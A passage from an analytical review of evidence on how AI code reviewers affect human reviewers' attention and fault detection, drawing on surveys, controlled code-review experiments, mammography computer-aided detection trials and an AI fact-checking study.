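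Participants generally preferred the AI to review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Those who knew the code well were more inclined to start on their own. One participant would let the AI do most of the review for small, low-risk changes. Another worried that focusing on the AI's suggestions would lead them to miss other problems, and a participant suggested that the reviewer look for problems first and then ask the AI whether there are any more. This order should keep the AI from narrowing the reviewer's own search, but the reviewer would lose the initial help with getting oriented that participants liked.

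The researchers didn't count how many problems anyone found, so these preferences can't show which order works better. Zhong and colleagues cite the study as finding that AI assistance reduces reviewers' cognitive load and improves comprehension, but the study found only that some of its ten participants said it did.

The largest survey took place in July and August 2026, so it covers much newer tools than the company records. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. All the researchers work at Microsoft except one, who was an intern there. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of those used it at least half the time.

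Asked about their own reviews, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made the reviews faster and 11% said slower. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests (a correlation of 0.16). Overall, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI began to write code, and 22% said it had become easier.

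The survey also shows that many people already use AI to direct their attention during review. Among those asked how they used it, 79% used it to help them understand a pull request and guide their review, and 25% used it to rank the changes within a pull request. When they came across AI comments on a pull request, 57% used the comments to understand the pull request or decide where to look.

Many of the same people doubted that this was safe. Respondents said how often various problems came up, and these are the shares who answered "about half the time" or more:

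- AI comments were too long or complex (53%).
- AI comments didn't catch all the important issues (54%).
- They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI (46%).
- Authors didn't engage with the AI's comments (45%).

Newman and colleagues list helpful strategies for the other main problems, but respondents offered none for relying too much on AI. 47% of respondents said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often. This could be crowding out, but it could just as well come from having more code to read, and a survey can't separate the two. One interviewee described the harm that iabervon had warned of, in which people followed AI comments that sounded sensible but were wrong, and introduced problems.

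The interviews and the survey sometimes contradict each other. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments more often than before, while survey respondents reported that this had become rarer. Newman and colleagues picked most of the interviewees because they commented on the most pull requests, but chose the people to survey at random. Heavy reviewers may see the worst of the problem, so their quotations shouldn't be treated as typical of all reviewers. Only 9% of those invited to take the survey gave usable answers, which limits its reliability too.

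### Why people can like a tool that doesn't lighten their load

Reviewers may be right that AI speeds up each review and still end up with more work. If an AI reviewer cut the time per review by a fifth while pull requests rose by 35.7%, as in Woodruff's summary of the Harvard data, total review time would rise by about 9%. Reviewers would then answer favourably when surveyed about speed but unfavourably when asked whether they were keeping up.

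Reviewers who use AI more also have more trouble keeping up, probably mainly because heavy workloads lead them to use it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day. Such reviewers might be doing even worse without AI. A company could test this by giving the tool to a random half of its teams. Newman and colleagues ran a survey, so they couldn't assign the tool at random, and they had hardly anyone to compare with because almost everyone they asked had at least seen AI review comments.

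People's sense of speed may also differ from the records. At Beko, 10 of the 22 developers surveyed thought the AI reviewer had sped up development, although pull requests were taking longer to close. Both can be true, because a pull request can sit waiting without taking up anyone's time. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, where the tool gave reviewers extra comments to judge, 24 of the 37 people who answered a survey said it slowed them down. The slowdown was small, with a median of 43 seconds per patch at Ubisoft, and 23 of the 37 would still use such a tool at least sometimes. One said reviews took a bit longer but were better.

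The reviews may well have been better, but reviewers are badly placed to judge. They notice when a tool finds a bug they had overlooked or raises a false alarm. If they and the tool both miss a bug, it usually shows up much later, when nobody is likely to connect it with the review. The 78% who said AI had improved their reviews were therefore basing their answers mostly on the bugs it had found. Their answers are good evidence that the tools find some real problems, but they don't establish whether fewer bugs get through.

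Developers in several of these studies wanted the AI review to happen before a human reviewer is involved. Respondents to the Microsoft survey rated having the author or an AI tool check the code first as the most helpful strategy. A WirelessCar participant also suggested an earlier AI review, and the Mozilla and Ubisoft reviewers thought that some of RevMate's comments would have been more useful to the author. Reviewing earlier would spare reviewers some obvious mistakes and a lot of comments. But as with static analysers, authors could revise a change until the tool makes no more comments, which would leave the human reviewer mostly with faults that the AI fails to detect.

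## Controlled experiments with human code reviewers

By planting bugs in code, researchers can find out which ones reviewers miss, which they can't learn from a company's logs. Researchers can then measure the effect of an AI review by giving it to only some of the reviewers. Few teams have run such experiments on code review, and most of the experiments are small.

### Starting from a GPT-4 review

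Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the most direct test. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, half in Java and half in Python. Each developer reviewed one program without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase them, but told participants that they came from a tool, to simulate a future AI reviewer that misses nothing.

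Participants could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 for each kind of help.

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review supplied (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
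| Distinct lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, they would have found about 71%. Instead they found a median of 50%, the same as with no help. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to and found hardly any other planted issues.

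They cite the drop from 484 to 371 distinct lines as evidence of this narrowing, but part of that drop is automatic. Two reviewers who keep the same GPT-4 comment are commenting on the same line, so the count would fall even if both searched as widely as before. The number of lines covered in each review didn't clearly change. The regression estimate is about 5 more lines with a GPT-4 review, with a standard error of 12. The reviews became more alike, which matters to a team that relies on several reviewers to catch different things, but this doesn't show that each person searched less.

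A rough calculation from the averages suggests that giving people a review need not reduce their own search. Reviewers with no help reported 7.7 issues. About two of these were planted, since the programs had four planted issues on average and reviewers found about half, so they reported between five and six others. Reviewers given the complete review reported almost the same number, 5.6, beyond the issues it listed. Reviewers given the GPT-4 review added 4.7 issues of their own, which is fewer than 7.7, but GPT-4 had already listed some of the issues they would otherwise have raised.

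Neither kind of review saved time. Reviews with help took longer on average, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar slowdown in Meta's randomised trial, run in October and November 2024, of a tool that writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches to code authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

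### How much the result rules out

The finding that GPT-4's reviews made no difference to detection is much less certain than it appears from the matching medians. In the regression, the GPT-4 review changed the log odds of finding a planted issue by an estimated −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.50 to 1.98. For an issue that half of unaided reviewers find, that interval corresponds to a detection rate of 33% to 66% with GPT-4's help.

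Even this range is probably too narrow, because the regression treats every planted issue as a separate observation and has no term for the individual reviewer, even though a careful reviewer is likely to find several issues in the same program. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have too few participants and call for replications.

About 14 of the 48 planted issues were functional defects, and the others were problems such as duplicated code, overlong methods and misleading documentation. The researchers describe the planted issues as high-severity because two outside developers gave them an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. Additional issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The two developers agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315). The result therefore provides little evidence about severe bugs in particular.

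Participants reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines instead of diffs. A person can read all of a 75-line program with some care, so attention was less scarce than in a change spread over forty files. A pointer might help more in a large change, because a reviewer without one would never reach some of the code. It might also do more harm, because the reviewer would have more unflagged code to neglect.

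GPT-4 is also a weak reviewer by current standards. For example, it missed that a program for converting numbers between formats used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Reviewers who received the complete reviews reported nearly all the planted issues, which shows how much depends on the quality of the tool. It also shows that people will accept correct findings they believe came from a machine, at least in an experiment where rejecting a finding saves them no work.

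### When help outweighs crowding out

A simple condition determines whether a tool raises the number of faults found. Let *r* be the share of faults that the tool finds and *s* the share that a reviewer finds without it. With the tool's findings in view, the reviewer finds only a share *t* of the faults that the tool missed. If the reviewer accepts all the tool's true findings, the tool helps when

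*r* + (1 − *r*)*t* > *s*.

Take 100 faults and the figures from the GPT-4 experiment, *r* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.50. The tool finds 42 faults and leaves 58. The reviewer has to find more than 8 of those 58, or about 14%, for the total to exceed the 50 that an unaided reviewer would find. Since the observed total was also about 50%, the reviewers in the experiment were close to this break-even point. (This is approximate, since the 42% is a mean and the 50% a median.)

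The difference between 50% and 14% measures the tool's effect on the reviewers' own detection rate only if the 58 faults GPT-4 missed were as easy for people to find as the 42 it caught. Suppose instead that unaided reviewers would have found all 42. They would then have found only 8 of the other 58, or 14%, without any help. In that case, the GPT-4 review would not have kept them from finding any faults, and would only have pointed out ones they were going to notice anyway.

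Both explanations are probably partly right. Tufano and colleagues don't report how often unaided reviewers found the issues that GPT-4 missed, but they have published their data, so someone could work it out. If the tool and the reviewers find the same faults, a company needs a tool with different strengths. If the tool narrows people's search, the company should instead change when or how reviewers see its findings.

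The break-even figure also assumes that reviewers accept true findings. Reviewers kept about 81% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews (7.1 of 8.8), although the paper's summary gives the average as 89%. If they had rejected true and false findings at the same rate, they would have kept only 34 of the 42, and the reviewer would have needed to find 28% of the remaining faults to break even instead of 14%. They probably rejected mostly weak comments, given how readily they accepted the complete reviews. But people who use a noisy tool every day may start to dismiss its true findings, as Coverity's customers did.

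If *r* exceeds *s* and the team accepts every true finding, the total can't fall below what an unaided reviewer finds. For example, if a tool finds 60 of 100 faults and an unaided reviewer finds 50, the team has at least 60 even if the reviewer stops looking altogether. Tools that find more faults than people do are therefore safer in this one respect, and the best current models may well do so for many kinds of code.

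The total number of faults caught can rise even while reviewers catch fewer of the faults that only people notice, because the tool misses those. Yang and colleagues report that humans and the best agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench. About 10 percentage points of that came from bugs that only the humans caught, which a reviewer who relied entirely on the agent would miss. The formula also counts every fault equally, but a team would be worse off if it caught twenty more misleading code comments and missed one vulnerability that let strangers read its customers' data. Someone who wants to get a particular fault past review would choose one that the tool misses, and for that fault only *t* matters.

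Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has finished. The total share of bugs found then can't fall below *s*, the share the reviewer finds alone, however bad the tool is, as long as reviewers don't become less careful because they know a tool will check after them. If the reviewer found 50% of the bugs and the tool found 42% of the rest, the total would be 71%. But the reviewer has to do a full review and then read the tool's comments, so this order doesn't help a team that adopted the tool to save time. Nobody has tested it against the usual order in an experiment with planted bugs.

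In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help human reviewers by criticising code written by ChatGPT. For the training data, contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them as if they had found them during a review. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review code.

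Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and their critiques included fewer invented problems. They therefore either found few bugs that the critic missed or rejected about as many true findings as they added. The contractors seem to have been most useful for removing false alarms. However, they reviewed fairly short ChatGPT answers rather than changes to a large program they knew well, where a human reviewer should have the most to add.

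### A comment that reminds reviewers what to look for

Pointing out one bug to reviewers can also make them better at searching the rest of the code. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this in *Primers or Reminders?*, a study that predates code review by language models. Each of the 85 participants, most of them working programmers, reviewed one of two small Java changes containing three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then recorded which participants found the other two bugs.

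In the first change, the comment was about a missing null check on a value passed to a method. Reviewers don't usually look for this because they expect the calling code to have checked already. In the second change, the comment was about a wrong result for an unusual input, which reviewers normally look for.

| Change | Bug to find | Found with comment visible | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
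| First (comment on a null check) | Same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second (comment on an unusual input) | Same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the null check raised the odds of finding the second such bug about twelvefold. The interval is very wide (2 to 68), but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance. Reviewers who missed the bug without the comment often said they never check for null or had been concentrating on the program's logic. An AI reviewer that reports one instance of an overlooked problem could therefore help a person find others that the AI missed, and *t* would rise instead of fall for faults of that type.

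Spadini and colleagues found no significant fall in detection of the other type of bug, and conclude that existing comments act as reminders without distracting reviewers. The evidence that comments act as reminders is much stronger than the evidence that they don't distract. In both code changes, people who saw the comment were somewhat less likely to find the unrelated bug. Across the two changes, 27 of 43 found it with the comment (63%) and 30 of 42 without it (71%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 11.

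A drop of 9 points on faults that nobody has flagged would matter to a team that reviews thousands of changes, though the researchers argue that the effect would be trivial even if a larger sample made it statistically significant. The experiment is compatible with no crowding out, but also with enough to cancel the benefit of a mediocre tool.

An AI reviewer might well produce a different result. Participants in Spadini and colleagues' experiment saw one short, correct comment, while GPT-4's reviews in the later experiment raised nearly nine issues each. Readers can easily see that a single comment leaves most of the change unexamined, but a long, orderly review may look complete. The single comment also appeared to come from a colleague, and reviewers may expect a different level of thoroughness from a machine.

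### Risk information

Other experiments gave reviewers hints without pointing to a fault. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a prototype called Gherald, which shows how experienced a change's author is and how often its files and methods have had bugs. Gherald doesn't read the code for faults. It calculates the risk of a file or method as

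log(*C* + 2) × (*B* + 1) / (*C* − *B* + 1),

where *C* is the number of recent changes and *B* the number of recent bugs, with older ones counting for less. A file with the equivalent of ten recent changes and four recent bugs scores nearly eight times as high as one with ten changes and no bugs. Gherald then averages the scores across the files or methods in a change and compares the result with other changes from the previous six months.

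The experiment used changes to Apache Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities. Each of the 48 participants ranked three changes by risk and then reviewed them for bugs. The 26 people with Gherald found 30% of the known bugs on average, compared with 12% for the 22 people without it. Half of those with Gherald found at least one bug, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. The group with Gherald also ranked the changes more accurately.

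This is encouraging because the information takes little computation to produce and doesn't show where in a method the bug is. It may have worked by making reviewers more suspicious of code they would otherwise have approved. But the evidence is fragile. The p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in Gherald's favour. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 90 finished the experiment. They then excluded 42 of those for reasons such as unusual completion times, superficial reviews or saying they hadn't fully understood the tasks. If Gherald affected who met those criteria, the exclusions could have biased the comparison.

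The mix of changes also favoured the tool. In every set, two of the three changes contained a known bug, compared with only 5% of the changes in the project's filtered history, and extra suspicion is more useful when most changes are faulty. In daily use, most of the changes that Gherald marked as risky would be harmless, as with Meta's risk scores, and reviewers might learn to ignore its warnings. No change had more than 200 lines, so the experiment doesn't show whether risk information helps people divide their attention within a large change.

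### Instructions and checklists

A single instruction can affect what people find more than any of these tools did. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change with two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' private data to an error log. The other was the use of MD5, an outdated method for scrambling passwords that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, and the rest learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Some of this second group also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a shorter one with only the seven relevant to this change.

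| Instructions | Found the leak in the error log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, which doesn't match its own counts.)

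The instruction multiplied the odds of detection by eight. Braz and colleagues describe this as making detection eight times as likely, but for MD5 the probability roughly tripled. That is still a very large effect for one sentence, and the code was the same in every group. Many of the developers evidently knew enough to recognise the flaws but weren't thinking about security. Those who missed the leak without the instruction most often said they had been looking at something else, such as the structure of the code.

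The checklists seemed to add nothing to the instruction alone, although both had items that pointed to the two kinds of flaw. But the estimates are imprecise. Compared with the instruction alone, the tailored checklist had an odds ratio of 1.33 for finding MD5 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 4.1), so it could have helped substantially or made reviewers less likely to find it.

Directing attention to the right line won't help a reviewer who can't recognise the fault there. One participant explained that they had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice, not knowing how weak it was. An AI reviewer that explains why MD5 is unsafe might help where a checklist can't, although the human reviewer would have to trust the explanation or check it.

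The change had no other planted faults, so the experiment couldn't detect whether people looking for security problems overlooked ordinary bugs. This would be worth testing, because a change's author can also direct reviewers through its description. If the description affects reviewers anywhere near as much as the researchers' one sentence did, it could determine which faults they find.

### Highlights in the wrong place

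Meta hasn't measured whether its highlights help reviewers find faults, but *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested highlights on a related task. People who maintain databases of security flaws often need to identify which past change fixed a particular flaw. In the study, three annotators each judged 50 cases. For each case, they read a description of a flaw and tried to pick the fix from four changes. In some cases, a program had highlighted words in the changes that seemed relevant to the description.

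The researchers compared two ways of choosing which words to mark. LIME deletes words from the input and measures how much each deletion changes a language model's prediction. TfIdf-Highlight marks words that also appear in the description and are rare elsewhere. Annotators judged first from the code alone, then again after seeing the programmer's message for each change.

| Highlighting | Correct, code only | Correct, with message |
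|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% |
| LIME | 74% | 76% |
| TfIdf-Highlight | 66% | 76% |

Accuracy was lower with both kinds of highlighting. The annotators said they first looked for exact matches, such as a file name from the description, and read the code more closely if that didn't settle the question. The highlights helped only with the first step. In one case, the description was about an attacker reading files on a server, and the fix contained the words "file", "directory" and "path". TfIdf-Highlight marked none of them, because "file" is common in all code and the others weren't in the description. The highlights can also draw the reader towards a wrong change if it has more matching words than the right one.

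The mechanism is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish that highlighting does harm. If each method had about 50 of the 150 judgments, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily arise by chance. All three annotators co-wrote the paper, and one was a doctoral student who did better than the two undergraduates. It is also easier to match a fix to a description by keyword than to find an unknown fault that way. The study is a reason to test highlights before relying on them, and it shows that a highlight can reflect the model's reasoning without helping a person. TfIdf-Highlight reflected the model's decisions better than LIME did by the researchers' automatic measure, but the annotators were no more accurate with it.

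### Experiments with newer tools

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited it as their main evidence on how AI reviews affect human reviewers. In February, Crupi and colleagues had listed experiments on cooperation between human and AI reviewers as future work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a questionnaire study from October 2026, calls for controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

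Recent experiments have instead examined how people review code that they believe an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but headers attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompts that had supposedly produced them. The researchers rotated the headers, so some participants saw a section with a header and others saw the same section without one.

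Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label made little difference for very short sections, but added about 15 seconds for a 25-line section, an increase of 60%. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code the same way, so a mark on the code seems to shift attention without people noticing. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they used.

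The experiment didn't measure how many faults people found, although the files contained some. The paper also doesn't report whether the extra time on labelled sections reduced the time spent on the surrounding code. Participants had up to ten minutes per file, which may have been enough to read everything. Under a tighter limit, extra time on labelled sections would leave less time for the rest of the file.

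A label can attract reviewers' attention without changing their verdict. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports a November experiment in which each participant rated four pieces of code, three of them from earlier studies by Spadini and colleagues. The page randomly described the code's author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not. The author's seniority biased the ratings, even though it has nothing to do with whether the code is right, but the disclosure of AI use didn't.

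A useful replication of the GPT-4 experiment would have to be several times as large. Reliably distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 chances to find a fault in each condition, even if the chances are independent, and Tufano and colleagues had about 96. The replication should also include faults that the AI reviewer is known to miss, and compare how often people find them with and without its review. The difference would measure crowding out directly, whereas a count of all faults found mixes crowding out with the tool's own contribution.

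## Experiments with marked evidence outside software

Experiments on code review have been too small to settle whether a tool's findings draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of a change. Medicine has much more data on a similar tool, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. US regulators approved such software in 1998, and researchers have since compared well over a million readings with and without the marks. Cancer registries record which women were later diagnosed with cancer, so researchers can count the cases that radiologists missed.

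### Marks in routine screening

Computer-aided detection software marks each spot on a mammogram that might be a tumour, and the radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for tests. Only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer at a given screening, so nearly all the marks are false alarms. The marks would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women in the most optimistic estimate that Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that cancer.

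Seven US centres that installed the software by 2002 called back 13.2% of women afterwards, up from 10.1%, and did 20% more biopsies. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. With only 156 cancers after installation, the comparison could have missed a moderate gain in detection, but a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres had similar results. According to NEJM Clinician, call-backs rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity (the medical term for recall) didn't change.

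Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the marks and 129,807 read without them. The 271 radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the marks and 87.3% without. They correctly cleared about 91.5% of women without cancer either way. After adjustment for differences between the women, the 95% confidence interval for the marks' effect on the share of cancers found runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one, which is good evidence against a large benefit.

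The evidence of harm is weaker. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software's marks and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with the marks and 89.6% without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between them, and crowding out would produce such a drop. But their 45,990 readings without marks would have included only about 230 cancers, so the gap is roughly 14 cancers. The radiologists may also have used the software more often for difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, though they also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible tumours if the software had not marked them.

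### Laboratory searches for rare cancers

In a laboratory, researchers can control where the marks go. For *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues inserted tumours into real mammograms and asked people without medical training to find them. Each experiment had 24 participants. In the versions that imitated screening, 2% of the images contained a cancer. Some experiments used a red box as the software's mark. When an image had a cancer, the box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared elsewhere 20% of the time, and was absent the other 20%.

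| Situation | Cancers missed when the tumour always looked the same | Cancers missed when people searched for eight kinds of lump |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box somewhere else | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Boxes in use, but none on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Average with boxes in use | 11.5% | 9.9% |

(The averages weight the three kinds of image by how often they appeared.)

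Kunar and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the boxes. But much of the gap between 3.0% and 24.4% reflects how well a correct box works. A fairer test of crowding out is to compare misplaced boxes with the experiments that had no boxes. Misplaced boxes raised the miss rate by only four or five percentage points in that comparison, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

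In the easier search, images without a box had a much larger effect. Participants missed 25.8% of the cancers in these images, compared with 10.2% when no images in the experiment had boxes. They may have taken an unmarked image to be clear. The harder search didn't repeat this result. Boxes in that search halved the share of cancers that people missed overall, but false alarms rose from 13% of healthy images to about 36%, so some of the benefit came from people reporting lumps more readily.

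Trained radiologists might be less easily misled, but they also have difficulty with rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal work. The hospital's experts missed a much higher share of these cancers than radiologists did in a session where half the cases had cancer.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had people search for cancers before seeing boxes that marked the tool's findings, the order Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review. Participants missed fewer cancers this way than when the boxes appeared from the start, with no increase in false alarms. When the boxes were optional, participants asked for them in only 34% of trials.

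Searching before seeing the marks also has a drawback. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image on their first pass. US regulators already require radiologists to read each mammogram before seeing the marks, yet the large US comparisons found no benefit. Either radiologists don't always follow the rule or reading first isn't enough to make weak software useful.

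### The Swedish trial

Newer AI has done much better in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

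*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Some are new tumours, but others were present at the screening and missed by the radiologists. The rates below come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), epocrates and an expert panel's review, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

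| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The increase in cancers found at screening is too large to be chance. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, since it comes from about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the usual method, and it was. This result is weaker than AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers.

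Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Some of these would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. According to AusDoc, the AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, though this comparison covers even fewer cases.

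Stronger AI is one likely reason for the better results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* finds that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. It could therefore refer many cancers that people would otherwise have missed to a second reader. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers.

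MASAI also changed how many people read each image, whereas the US centres mostly added marks to a radiologist's existing work. How readers are allocated may matter even with weaker software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women that compared a single reader using the older marks to two readers. According to Kunar and colleagues' summary, the two methods found cancer at comparable rates, so the marks may have made up for the lack of a second reader.

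MASAI tested the risk scores, the marks and the new allocation together, so its results don't show how much the marks contributed. The marks may have helped, or they may have narrowed the radiologists' search while the better allocation more than offset that harm. A third group with the risk scores but no marks could have separated these effects.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone, but both radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

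### Evidence without a verdict

The mammography studies compare marks with no marks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what else a tool should show. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

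On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's output. The table compares the main AI-assisted groups with the group that worked alone.

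| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Clearly worse |
| Verdict and confidence only | Better | Worse |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
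| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

A verdict led to overreliance when reasoning or a confidence figure came with it. Adding the confidence figure didn't prevent this, even though the AI was unsure about every one of these sentences and the figure was fairly accurate. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% from 69.3% without help. (The separate figures for raters without help imply an average nearer 67%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

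The evidence that quotations help is promising but not secure. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none, and the p-value for quotations was 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 19%. In a follow-up, 264 people used the quotations, and the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the people without help had done their ratings earlier, and some people in the follow-up had practised since then.

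Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first, apparently because of practice. By then, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced it. Help that works for newcomers may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

The combined method also depends on people being right where the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found this in only 8.9% of cases across a wider range of tasks. Simply combining the two sets of judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

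### What carries over to code

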